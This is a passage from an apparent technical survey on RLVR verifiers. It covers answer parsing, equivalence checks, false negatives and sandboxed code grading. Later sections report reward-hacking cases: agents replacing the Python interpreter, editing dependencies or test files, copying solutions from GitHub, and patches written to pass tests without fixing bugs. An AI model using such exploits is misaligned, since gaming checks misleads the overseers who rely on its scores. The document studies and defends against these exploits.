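| + tight numeric parsing | 0 of 120 | 0 |
| JSON: required keys only | 437 of 500 | 0.874 |
| + tool name | 374 of 500 | 0.748 |
| + argument values | 187 of 500 | 0.374 |
| + no extra keys | 124 of 500 | 0.248 |
| + no duplicate keys | 62 of 500 | 0.124 |
| + exactly one object | 0 of 500 | 0 |

For code, the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.26 when the verifier stopped accepting printed answers, and to 0 when it ran hidden tests. The contradiction check for mathematics removed nothing, perhaps because the marker requirement, which was applied first, had caught the contradictory outputs.

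The sizes of the drops depend heavily on Ray's choice of test cases. Ray generated eight kinds of faulty tool call, and four of the five added JSON checks each removed 62 or 63 of the 500 cases, almost exactly an eighth. The duplicate-key check therefore seems to account for a 12-point drop because about an eighth of the cases had duplicate keys. A real policy might produce duplicate keys far less often, or far more often once they earned a reward.

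Ray also tested whether a simple optimiser would find the bugs. One experiment repeatedly sampled answer templates, kept those with high rewards and altered them. With the buggy mathematics verifier, the average reward in the final round was 0.967, although the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of the answers. A small learning algorithm with one adjustable weight per template reached a similar average reward of 0.972, and the strict verifier accepted 16.9% of its answers. In 94 of 100 trials, a search against the buggy mathematics reward took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that earned a reward, and no trial took more than four.

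### Existing validators and the limits of the study

Because these bugs were planted, Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source tools. Given 40 correct and 60 wrong mathematics outputs, the widely used library math-verify accepted all the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Those 10 had the right value in the prose but did not give it as a marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the study's stricter contract, so it is not necessarily a bug in math-verify.

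A second verifier, which used the algebra library SymPy to check only the final answer, accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray treats this narrower coverage as a trade-off for a lower false-positive rate, but it would cause the verifier to reject correct answers only if the test included a wider range of correct outputs.

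The third tool, jsonschema, failed to parse any of the 80 faulty tool calls that Ray gave it, and so rejected them all. Its perfect score is therefore no evidence of how well it validates calls it can parse. Recording a parse status separates calls that couldn't be parsed from calls that were parsed and then rejected.

The same caution applies to the strict verifiers' zero false positives, because the JSON and code sets contained no correct outputs and a verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. In a separate set of 20 programs, the strict code verifier accepted all 4 correct ones and rejected all 16 wrong ones, while the buggy verifier accepted all 20. All the fuzzing tasks were synthetic, and Ray did not train a language model. The study is good evidence that small parser bugs can let many wrong outputs earn rewards and that simple search finds these bugs, but it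 doesn't estimate how quickly a real policy would find them.

### How extraction changes measured scores

Changing the parser can change a score a lot even when the model's outputs stay the same. When the Tülu team switched from one answer format to three, some MATH scores rose by up to 10 points. Verma shows the effect more cleanly by scoring a single set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, requiring a number after the marker `####` gave 87.87%, and searching for an equals sign or phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%. The third rule was the loosest in some ways but scored worst because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

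Lenient extraction usually raises scores, especially for models that ignore the requested format, but it can also lower them. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models process, one model scored 17 points lower under the last-number rule than under the strict rule. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, scored a model with both strict and lenient rules before and after reinforcement learning.

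| Source | Model and test | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| zip2zip++ | Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 37% | 75% |
| zip2zip++ | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 12% | 36% |
| zip2zip++ | A 14-billion-parameter model, GSM8K | 66% | 49% |
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B before training, GSM8K | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B after one training run, GSM8K | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Training raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 19.9 points under the strict rule but by only 4.2 points under the last-number rule. About four-fifths of the strict gain therefore came from writing answers where the strict rule could find them. Two other training runs gave similar results.

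Lyu found the same effect in released models. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with one that also accepted answers stated in the text. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain reported by extractors from public code disappeared under Lyu's extractor. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently, and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

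The effect varies between models, though. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, only about 2% of the gain was due to format. That base model already boxed almost every answer when asked to, so training could do little to improve its formatting.

Changing the answer extractor can change models' scores without changing the conclusions drawn from comparing them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared an automatic extraction rule with extraction by people for some high-scoring models. With human extraction, Claude 3 Opus's score on a new set of problems rose from 82.5% to 95.2%, but the paper's conclusions about whether models had overfitted to GSM8K stayed the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) likewise reports that model rankings barely changed when the extraction of Korean answers was improved.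 But in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), switching from strict to flexible extraction almost eliminated an accuracy gap between two ways of compressing a model's cache.

Stable model rankings are weaker evidence of a parser's reliability for training than for evaluation. Errors that affect all models equally don't change their rankings, but in training each wrong verdict changes the advantages within its group.

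### What strictness costs

A strict parser can make rewards on a hard problem much rarer. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 10% of its rollouts but puts its answer in the required box in only 30%, and the two are independent. The parser then rewards only 3% of rollouts. With eight rollouts per group, the chance that none earns a reward rises from 43% to 78%. The policy learns neither the mathematics nor the format from a group with no rewards.

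The format is usually easier to learn than the mathematics. Lyu cites a Xiaomi report in which researchers observed that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly taught their model to fit the answer extractor. If this phase is short, it does little harm. The OLMo results don't show whether a lenient reward would have taught the model more mathematics. Testing that would require a second set of runs trained with a lenient reward.

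Developers can reduce the number of correct answers a strict parser rejects without letting it accept answers from anywhere in the text. They can put an example of the required format in the prompt, or teach the format with a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They can also give a small reward for correct format, though this creates incentives of its own. The parser can also require the answer in a fixed place but accept more than one way of writing it. For example, if the dice grammar allowed percentages, with an explicit rule that 75% means 0.75, the parser would accept more correct answers without searching the prose.

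A lenient parser is still useful for monitoring. A developer can run it alongside the strict parser, leaving its result out of the reward, to count how many apparently correct answers the strict parser rejects. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* offers a reasonable design. When a response has no boxed answer, its fallback looks for an explicit final statement, then a concluding inference, then the last line. It keeps both answers when the model writes "3/4 or 1/4", and it has no access to the reference answer.

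### Parsers in current libraries

Explicit markers are older than RLVR. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) taught its model by example to write "The final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." The closing phrase marks the end of the answer for the parser. Current libraries mostly use one of four formats.

| Format | Suitable for | What to check |
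|---|---|---|
| `####` before the answer | A single number | Whether other text can follow the number |
| `\boxed{}` | Mathematics | Nested braces, several boxes, and what happens without a box |
| Answer tags | Text, code or several fields | Repeated tags and missing closing tags |
| Exact JSON | Tool calls and structured answers | Duplicate keys, extra keys and text around the object |

The name of an answer format is a poor guide to how strict its parser is. In Prime Intellect's verifiers library, the function that extracts boxed answers returns the original text by default when it finds no box. With `strict=True`, which the library's own math scorer uses, it returns an empty string instead. A developer who calls the function directly and keeps the default could pass an entire unboxed response to the answer comparison.

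TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library for PyTorch, uses answer tags. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, the library's parser for MATH takes the contents of the first pair of tags and does not check for others. If the correct answer were 3/4, a policy that wrote 3/4 in one pair and 1/2 in the next would get full reward. The code tests mathematical equivalence if math-verify is installed and otherwise compares lightly cleaned strings, so the same rollout could earn different rewards on two machines.

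An older TorchRL parser for GSM8K treats the whole response as XML, in which a bare `<` or `&` is an error. If a rollout's reasoning contains "a < b", parsing fails and the parser returns an empty answer, even if the tagged answer is correct. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* scores answers more loosely, giving partial credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the extracted text, so an answer of 15 earns some credit when the correct answer is 5. An output that fails to parse still gets 10 points out of 100.

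### When constrained decoding helps

Constrained decoding enforces the format as the model writes. Before each token, a program blocks every token that would break a grammar, and the model chooses among the rest. With a suitable grammar, a finished answer can't have a missing bracket or text around the JSON object. A grammar that lists each key once in a fixed order also prevents duplicate keys, but a general JSON grammar doesn't.

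Constraining the output to a grammar removes most parsing problems when the answer is a short field with a known structure, such as a number, an option letter or a tool call. A policy that needs to reason first can write freely until the closing tag, then follow the grammar. The output can still hit the token limit halfway through, and a valid answer can still be wrong (Verma, chapter "Valid JSON Is Not a Correct Tool Call").

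Blocking tokens can also change an answer. Suppose the dice grammar allows any number but no percent sign. A policy about to write 75%, which is correct but in the wrong format, might write 75 and stop. The grammar allows that answer, but its value is wrong. A grammar that allows only numbers from 0 to 1 would block the 7 as well, and the policy would have to start its answer differently.

Restricting which tokens the model can sample also affects the reinforcement learning update. If the sampling program blocked some tokens, the training software has to block the same tokens when it calculates both probabilities in GRPO's ratio, or the ratio will be wrong. The policy also gets little practice at producing the format without the constraint, so developers will probably need the constraint in deployment too.

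## Deciding whether two answers are equal

After the parser returns a value, the verifier checks whether it equals the reference answer. A comparison that is too strict rejects correct answers, such as `27/36` in the dice problem, and one that is too loose rewards wrong ones.

### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest method normalises both answers, for example by replacing `\dfrac` (a larger LaTeX fraction) with `\frac`, and checks whether the strings match exactly. This is fast and seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it needs a special rule to match 0.75 with 3/4. Normalisation can also change an answer's meaning. Removing commas harmlessly turns 1,000 into 1000, but it also turns the pair (1,2) into (12).

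A numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and allows a small difference. With answer $a$, reference $b$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, the rule is either absolute or relative:

$$|a-b| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad |a-b| \le \varepsilon\,|b|$$

Both versions accept 0.75 for 3/4. An absolute tolerance can be too loose for small values. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 accepts 0 when the correct answer is a probability of 0.0004. A relative tolerance can be too loose for large values.

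Symbolic comparison uses an algebra library such as SymPy to parse both answers, subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. It can detect that $(a+5)(b+2)$ equals $ab+2a+5b+10$, which the other two methods miss. But the library may fail to parse an answer, run out of time, or fail to simplify a difference that is zero. Symbolic comparison also accepts unfinished work, so if a problem asks for 17 × 23, a policy can box `17*23` and be marked correct without calculating 391.

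The table compares five answers with the reference 3/4. It assumes that all three methods can read LaTeX fractions and that the numerical one accepts only a single number.

| Answer | Normalised strings | Numbers within 0.01% | Symbolic algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac{3}{4}` | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `0.75` | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| `27/36` | rejected | accepted | accepted |
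| `0.75001` | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| `1-1/4` | rejected | rejected | accepted |

The dice contract should accept the first three and reject the last two. None of the methods does this, but an exact comparison of fractions does. In Python, `Fraction("0.75") == Fraction("27/36")` is true and involves no rounding, and the parser's grammar has already rejected `1-1/4`.

Many verifiers compare answers as strings, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions, starting with the check that needs the least computation and moving on only if it fails. An answer passes if any stage accepts it, so each added stage can remove false negatives but can also add false positives, and a single loose stage can let through wrong answers that the others reject. A safer design stores the answer's type with the reference and uses it to select the comparison that follows the string check.

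```
equal(answer, reference, type):
    a, b = normalise(answer), normalise(reference)
    if a == b:                  return "equal"
    if type is exact number:    return compare_fractions(a, b)
    if type is measurement:     return compare_within(a, b, stated_tolerance)
    if type is expression:      return compare_symbolically(a, b, time_limit)
    return "not equal"
```

Each of the three comparison functions can return "equal", "not equal" or "no verdict".

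### An audit with rewritten answers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit of mathematics verifiers that Gupta and Joshi cite, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. Hugging Face, which publishes math-verify, had reported that an evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed LaTeX parsing. Xin wanted to know which forms of answer caused the rejections.

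The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic because sets and intervals are rare in existing datasets. Xin automatically rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a line break or turning `\frac{1}{2}` into `\dfrac{1}{2}`, so any rejection was a false negative and nobody had to judge it. Other rewrites deliberately changed the value, so any acceptance was a false positive. The correct verdict on a third group, which includes rewrites involving boxes and units, depends on the output contract, and Xin reported those results without counting them as errors. In total, the audit used 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 categories and collected 307,420 verdicts.

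Xin tested a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, two configurations of math-verify, and a cascade that tried an exact string match, then a numeric match within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then SymPy. The table covers only the categories that each verifier is meant to handle.

| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict | Accepted, out of those with a verdict |
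|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The string normaliser ranks first overall, but not on the answers from real datasets alone, where it accepted 87.8% and the cascade 88.3%. The two math-verify configurations accepted 84.1% and 57.5% of these answers. The gap between best and worst shrinks from 41 points to 31, which is still very large for programs meant to do the same job.

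Xin's counts by category imply that nearly half of the 49.9% disagreement between the two math-verify configurations involves forms that the plain-expression configuration is not designed to read, such as LaTeX fractions. Using that configuration for LaTeX answers would be the developer's mistake rather than a fault in the library, but the effect on rewards would be the same. Xin notes that papers almost never report which configuration they used.

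Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. These rewrites made up half of its test set, which partly explains their share of failures, but it also rejected 37.2% of them and only about 3% of everything else. The evidence is weaker for the plain-expression configuration, where whitespace and punctuation caused 74.1% of failures but also made up 68% of tests. That configuration did almost as badly on rewrites of LaTeX's math-mode markers. The string normaliser mostly handled whitespace well, but rejected 25.4% of conversions between fractions and decimals and 35.1% of rewritten square roots.

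The verifier can easily fix much of this by stripping surrounding whitespace and a final full stop from both answers before comparing them. The strict parser for the dice problem needs the same step before it applies its grammar, or it will report `\boxed{3/4.}` as malformed.

### Why a missing verdict is not a rejection

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. It failed only when the comparison crashed or could not parse the answer, which happened with every unreduced fraction and every set. The default math-verify configuration always returned a verdict, but a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. A single acceptance rate would not show that the cascade needs a better parser and math-verify needs better normalisation.

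Counting failures as rejections can also give a verifier a meaningless perfect score on wrong answers, as it did for jsonschema in Ray's study. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, and calculates error rates from those verdicts alone. When coverage is zero, Xin reports the error rate as "not applicable".

If the comparison crashes during training, scoring the answer 0 penalises the policy for a software fault. Dropping the rollout from its group avoids this, but a policy could then escape the penalty for a wrong answer by writing something the comparison cannot parse. A better first step is to record "no verdict" separately and try another comparison. If "no verdict" occurs more than a negligible number of times, the developer should fix the cause before training continues.

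### A tolerance that accepts the wrong integer

The cascade also had a serious false positive. Its numerical stage accepted any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so it allowed larger errors for larger answers.

| Reference answer | Largest accepted difference | Answer too large by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 101, rejected |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,001, rejected |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001, accepted |
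| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,001, accepted |

Xin's measurements match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its average false-positive rate on this test, 16.0%, therefore combines a rate of 0% in the first group with 100% in the second. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer. A developer might never see the error on grade-school word problems, because their answers are small. On counting problems, where answers are often large and being off by one is a typical mistake, the cascade would regularly reward wrong answers.

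If the reference is an integer, the verifier should require exact equality and compare the answers as integers or fractions. Converting them to double-precision floating-point numbers can make two different integers equal, because that format cannot represent every integer above $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion). An exact comparison can still accept 10000 and 10000.0 as equal. When the prompt asks for 5/12 rounded to three places, the verifier can compare the answer exactly with 0.417. The verifier should allow a tolerance only when the prompt states one, for instance for a measured length.

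### How often verifiers reject correct answers

Real policies do not write all of Xin's rewrites equally often, so a developer cannot use the audit to predict how many correct rollouts a verifier will reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as ground truth, and these agreed closely with the verdicts of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers. The table gives the share of correct answers that each rule-based verifier rejected.

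| Source of the questions | VERL (mostly string matching) | Qwen-Math | math-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

At least 98% of the answers that these verifiers accepted were right, so nearly all their errors were false negatives. The errors were more common on harder and more varied questions and with stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to write down. Better algebra would prevent some of the wrong rejections. For example, one verifier rejected $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ when the reference was the binomial coefficient "$n$ choose 4", which is the same quantity. Preventing others requires access to the question. An answer of 45° equals π/4 if the problem asks for an angle,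 but a verifier can't determine that from the two answers alone.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines only rejected answers. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer the Big-Math problems and collected 226,000 boxed answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models independently agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found 199 correct.

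This 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, but some later work quotes it as a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a verifier receives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and rejects all the wrong ones and 125 of the correct ones. Then 125 of its 325 rejections, or 38.5%, are mistakes, while its false-negative rate is 125 out of 800, or about 16%.

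In Xu and colleagues' data, equal answers most often failed to match because one of them contained ordinary language. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Stripping spaces and full stops would therefore fix only part of the problem on real outputs. A narrower output contract, such as one that allows only a number in the box, would prevent more of it by discouraging the policy from boxing phrases.

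False negatives also waste training data. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on hard problems, using eight rollouts per prompt, and re-checked the rewards afterwards with language models. Early in training, the rule-based verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. On about 15% of prompts, then, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no training signal. The policy solves these difficult problems only occasionally and has the most to learn from them.

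### Letting a model review the rejections

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer, so it makes sense to keep their acceptances and have a language model review only their rejections. The reviewer can then only change a reward from 0 to 1. This order also protects against a reviewer that is bad at easy cases. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used rejected 23% of correct answers to DeepScaleR questions when it worked alone. When it reviewed only the answers that math-verify had rejected, the share of correct answers rejected fell from 6.5% to 3.2%, but the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose from 0.5% to 1.4%.

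Training with this combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but took 25.7% longer. A reviewer fine-tuned for this task made a larger difference on general science, where rules alone reject about half of the correct answers. The policy trained with it scored 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, compared with 41.4 under math-verify alone.

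Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer, TinyV, to answer only "True" or "False". Using it added only 6% to training time and raised average scores from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These averages are somewhat favorable to the method, because the researchers trained on problems for which rules had rejected correct answers, and one of the four benchmarks consists of problems that are hard to verify. Without that benchmark, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. However, a rule-based verifier graded the other three benchmarks, so it may have rejected some correct answers in unusual forms.

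A more accurate verifier does not guarantee a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a model verifier that was far more accurate than math-verify on stored answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A policy can also learn to make a model verifier accept wrong answers, in the worst case until training collapses. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that output a verdict without written reasoning, and found these much harder to mislead in their tests.

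### Using appeals to estimate the error rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, send TinyV a random 10% of rejections rather than all of them. They call these appeals and use the results to estimate the false-negative rate. Suppose the rules accept 400 rollouts and reject 624. TinyV reviews about 62 of the rejections and overturns 10. Scaling up by ten gives an estimated 100 wrong rejections, so the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. The calculation assumes that every answer the rules accepted was correct and that TinyV's decisions are right. Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate by averaging it over successive updates.

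Their preferred correction is PGFC, the method that failed on wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's experiments. It uses the estimated false-negative rate, $\rho$, to give each rollout a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if the rules accept the answer} \\ \rho - 1 & \text{if they reject it} \end{cases}$$

If the rules wrongly reject 20% of correct rollouts, accepted rollouts get +0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The reward for correct rollouts then averages zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8), so wrong rejections no longer push the policy away from correct solutions on average. If the rules catch every wrong rollout, each one gets −0.8, and the policy learns by making them less likely.

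These weights are the original rewards of 1 and 0 minus 0.8. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update, and GRPO would cancel the constant when it subtracts the group mean. Cai and colleagues acknowledge both points, so they use the weights in place of advantages and skip the group mean and standard deviation. In the dice group with three accepted rollouts and five rejected ones, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, where GRPO would give +1.29 and −0.77. If the rules reject all eight, every rollout gets −0.8, so the group still contributes to the update, where GRPO would give every rollout zero. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping GRPO's normalisation and not from knowing the error rate.

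Cai and colleagues compared three reward schemes on four models. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rules alone | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

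The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over rules alone. But the correction did slightly worse than rules alone on two of the four models when the score was the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right.

Appeals without the correction lowered the average for three models, which seems to conflict with the gains from reviewing every rejection. Only a tenth of rejections went to appeal, so most wrong rejections stood and there was little to gain. The losses might instead come from the reviewer's errors. Cai and colleagues describe their reviewer as receiving the problem and the policy's solution, whereas Xu and colleagues trained TinyV to compare an answer with the reference. Using a language model's verdicts as the whole reward did worse than rules for all four models.

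PGFC's assumption of a uniform error rate is doubtful here too, because real verifiers fail on particular formats and often on several rollouts for the same prompt. The correction still helped when Cai and colleagues simulated errors that depended on format. They made the verifier wrongly reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and wrongly accept 20% of incorrect answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.9 with the correction and 17.6 without it, the latter below its score before training.

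When a comparison's errors follow a describable pattern, fixing the comparison is better than correcting for the errors. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a verifier rejected 0.028672 although it exactly equals the reference, 448/15625. Comparing the answers as fractions fixes this case and all others like it with very little computation. A developer can find such patterns by sending a sample of rejected answers to a model outside the training loop and reading the ones that model would accept. The policy gets no reward from this review, so training does not encourage it to mislead the reviewer.

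## Checking by execution: tests, schemas, constraints and proofs

A verifier can grade the dice problem by comparing two fractions because every correct answer is the same number. Many tasks have more than one correct output. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, and two agents can complete the same office task with the steps in a different order. For these tasks, the verifier runs the output or inspects its effects and checks for properties that every correct output should have.

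| Output | Check | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Unit tests | Right results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and how the program got its results |
| Agent's work with tools | Final state | The inspected records are right at the end | The steps taken, and anything not inspected |
| Tool call | Schema and values | A well-formed call with the expected arguments | Whether the call was needed, and whether it worked |
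| Reply to an instruction | Constraint checker | The text has the required countable property | Whether it answers the request |
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The formal statement is true for all inputs | Whether that statement describes the intended problem |

### A wrong program that passes its visible tests

Suppose the policy has to write a Python function that takes a number of sides $n$ and returns, as an exact `Fraction`, the probability that two fair $n$-sided dice have an even product. The prompt shows three tests, for dice with 6, 8 and 20 sides. All three expect 3/4. One rollout submits this:

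```
def even_product_probability(n):
    odd_faces = n // 2
    return 1 - Fraction(odd_faces, n) ** 2
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, which gives the right number of odd faces when $n$ is even but one too few when $n$ is odd (a five-sided die has three odd faces, not two). A second rollout ignores $n$ and always returns 3/4, and both rollouts pass every visible test.

| Sides | Correct value | Program that rounds down | Program that always returns 3/4 |
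|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8 or 20 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 21/25 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |

Hidden tests with 5 sides and 1 side catch both programs. The tests have to stay hidden because a policy that knows the inputs can write a table of the expected results. A safer grader would pick many values of $n$ at random and compare each result with a direct count of all $n^2$ pairs.

Hidden tests can also be unfair. Suppose the prompt hadn't asked for a `Fraction`. A correct program that returns ordinary decimals would pass all three visible tests, because a computer stores 0.75 exactly. It would fail the hidden test with 5 sides, because the stored value of 0.64 differs very slightly from 16/25. The policy would lose the reward over a requirement that wasn't in the prompt.

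Widely used test suites accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. In a study they cite, the original tests for MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the base-model samples that a longer set rejected. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong, so the longer set also rejected some correct programs.

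A program can return the right result on every input and still not do what the task asked. If a task asks for a new matrix-multiplication kernel (a small program for a graphics processor), a program that hands the multiplication to an existing library returns the right numbers but breaks the rules. Another task might allow the same library call for a minor step. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced an audit that checks outputs, library use and timing against each task's rules, and used it to assess six validators on 716 programs. Of the accepted programs that the audit could label, 51.7% to 66.9% failed it, depending on the validator. The validators also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the 172 programs that passed the audit. The collection includes programs constructed as test cases, so the first range doesn't estimate how often a policy would earn an undeserved reward.

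### Keeping the tests and the scorer out of reach

The scorer should check what a function returns and ignore what it prints, since a program can print the expected text without computing anything. The submitted code should also run in a separate process from the tests. Otherwise, it can alter the testing software or return an object that compares equal to anything. A safer scorer receives plain data, such as a numerator and a denominator, and compares it with the expected answer outside the submitted code's process.

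For larger tasks, a fresh process isn't enough, because the agent may have changed files in its sandbox (the closed environment where it works). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify real open-source projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent's changes to the code, called a patch, are correct. The original benchmark ran those tests in the agent's own sandbox. A scripted agent that fixed nothing but replaced the Python interpreter with a fake got full marks. Some real agents altered stored copies of other software that the project depended on, and those changes don't show in the patch. The new version copies only the patch into a clean environment and runs the tests there.

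Isolation protects honest agents as well. In 44 runs, an agent had edited files that belonged to the hidden tests, and the verifier then couldn't install those tests. Restoring the original files before installing the tests solved this.

The policy should not be able to find the reference solution either. Before Dan and colleagues cut off the network, one model was credited with solving 351 tasks on which it had copied solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects. Once they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Solutions can also leak from inside the sandbox, because a project's version history may contain the later change that fixed the bug. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a system of agents, describes environments that leaked solutions this way and one that returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. The developers had audited their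 environments before training, yet they made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

Time and memory limits stop a program with an infinite loop from stalling the training run, but they can also reject correct work. Dan and colleagues found that some tasks ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted towards the grade. Running just the relevant packages removed timeouts and memory failures on 253 tasks. A sensible limit is several times what the reference solution needs on the same machine. If the reference solution also times out, the machine is probably overloaded, and the verifier should record "no verdict" rather than mark the answer wrong.

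*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the combined effect of precautions like these. The benchmark gives agents multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, training a small model and reporting its accuracy. Each job has an honest solution, but shortcuts are available. Rules search each run's log for exploits, including reading files meant for the grader, changing the scoring code and making up intermediate results. A run can count as an exploit even if its final answer is right. In the baseline version, the grading script and its data sit beside the task files, which Thaman considers common practice. The hardened version restricts file access, protects the scoring files, applies strict schemas, rejects output it can't parse, randomises intermediate results and verifies each step.

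Across 13 models, hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure combined strict schemas, strict parsing and protected scoring files, and cut exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. The rates Thaman lists for each of the 13 models average 4.6%, so the 6.5% baseline may include the longer chains of tasks, where exploits were more common. To check the rules for flagging exploits, Thaman reviewed 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

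These models were not trained on the benchmark. A policy rewarded for each exploit over thousands of attempts would probably find more of them. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the same shortcuts open, exploit rates rose for every model, in the worst case from 13.9% to 22.3%.

Some developers therefore add a review after the tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model examined every submission that passed, and any it classed as an exploit got a reward of zero. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar correction and reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though that figure excludes any exploits the reviewer missed.

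### Wrong patches that pass

Even a perfectly isolated scorer rewards wrong patches if its tests don't check enough. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this is possible on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 read the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the real fix. It then proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

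Of the audit's 127 patches, 25 passed the tests, and they covered 14 tasks. Rajan compared each one with the real fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the tasks, the supposedly wrong patch turned out to be the real fix. On the other 11, or 22.4% of all tasks audited, the tests had accepted at least one patch that behaved differently from the real fix. An earlier version of the audit lacked this comparison and gave 28.6%, which is apparently the source of the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite.

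The result depends heavily on the attacker. Rajan ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times with the same prompt and three times without the excerpt from the real fix.

| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the real fix | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
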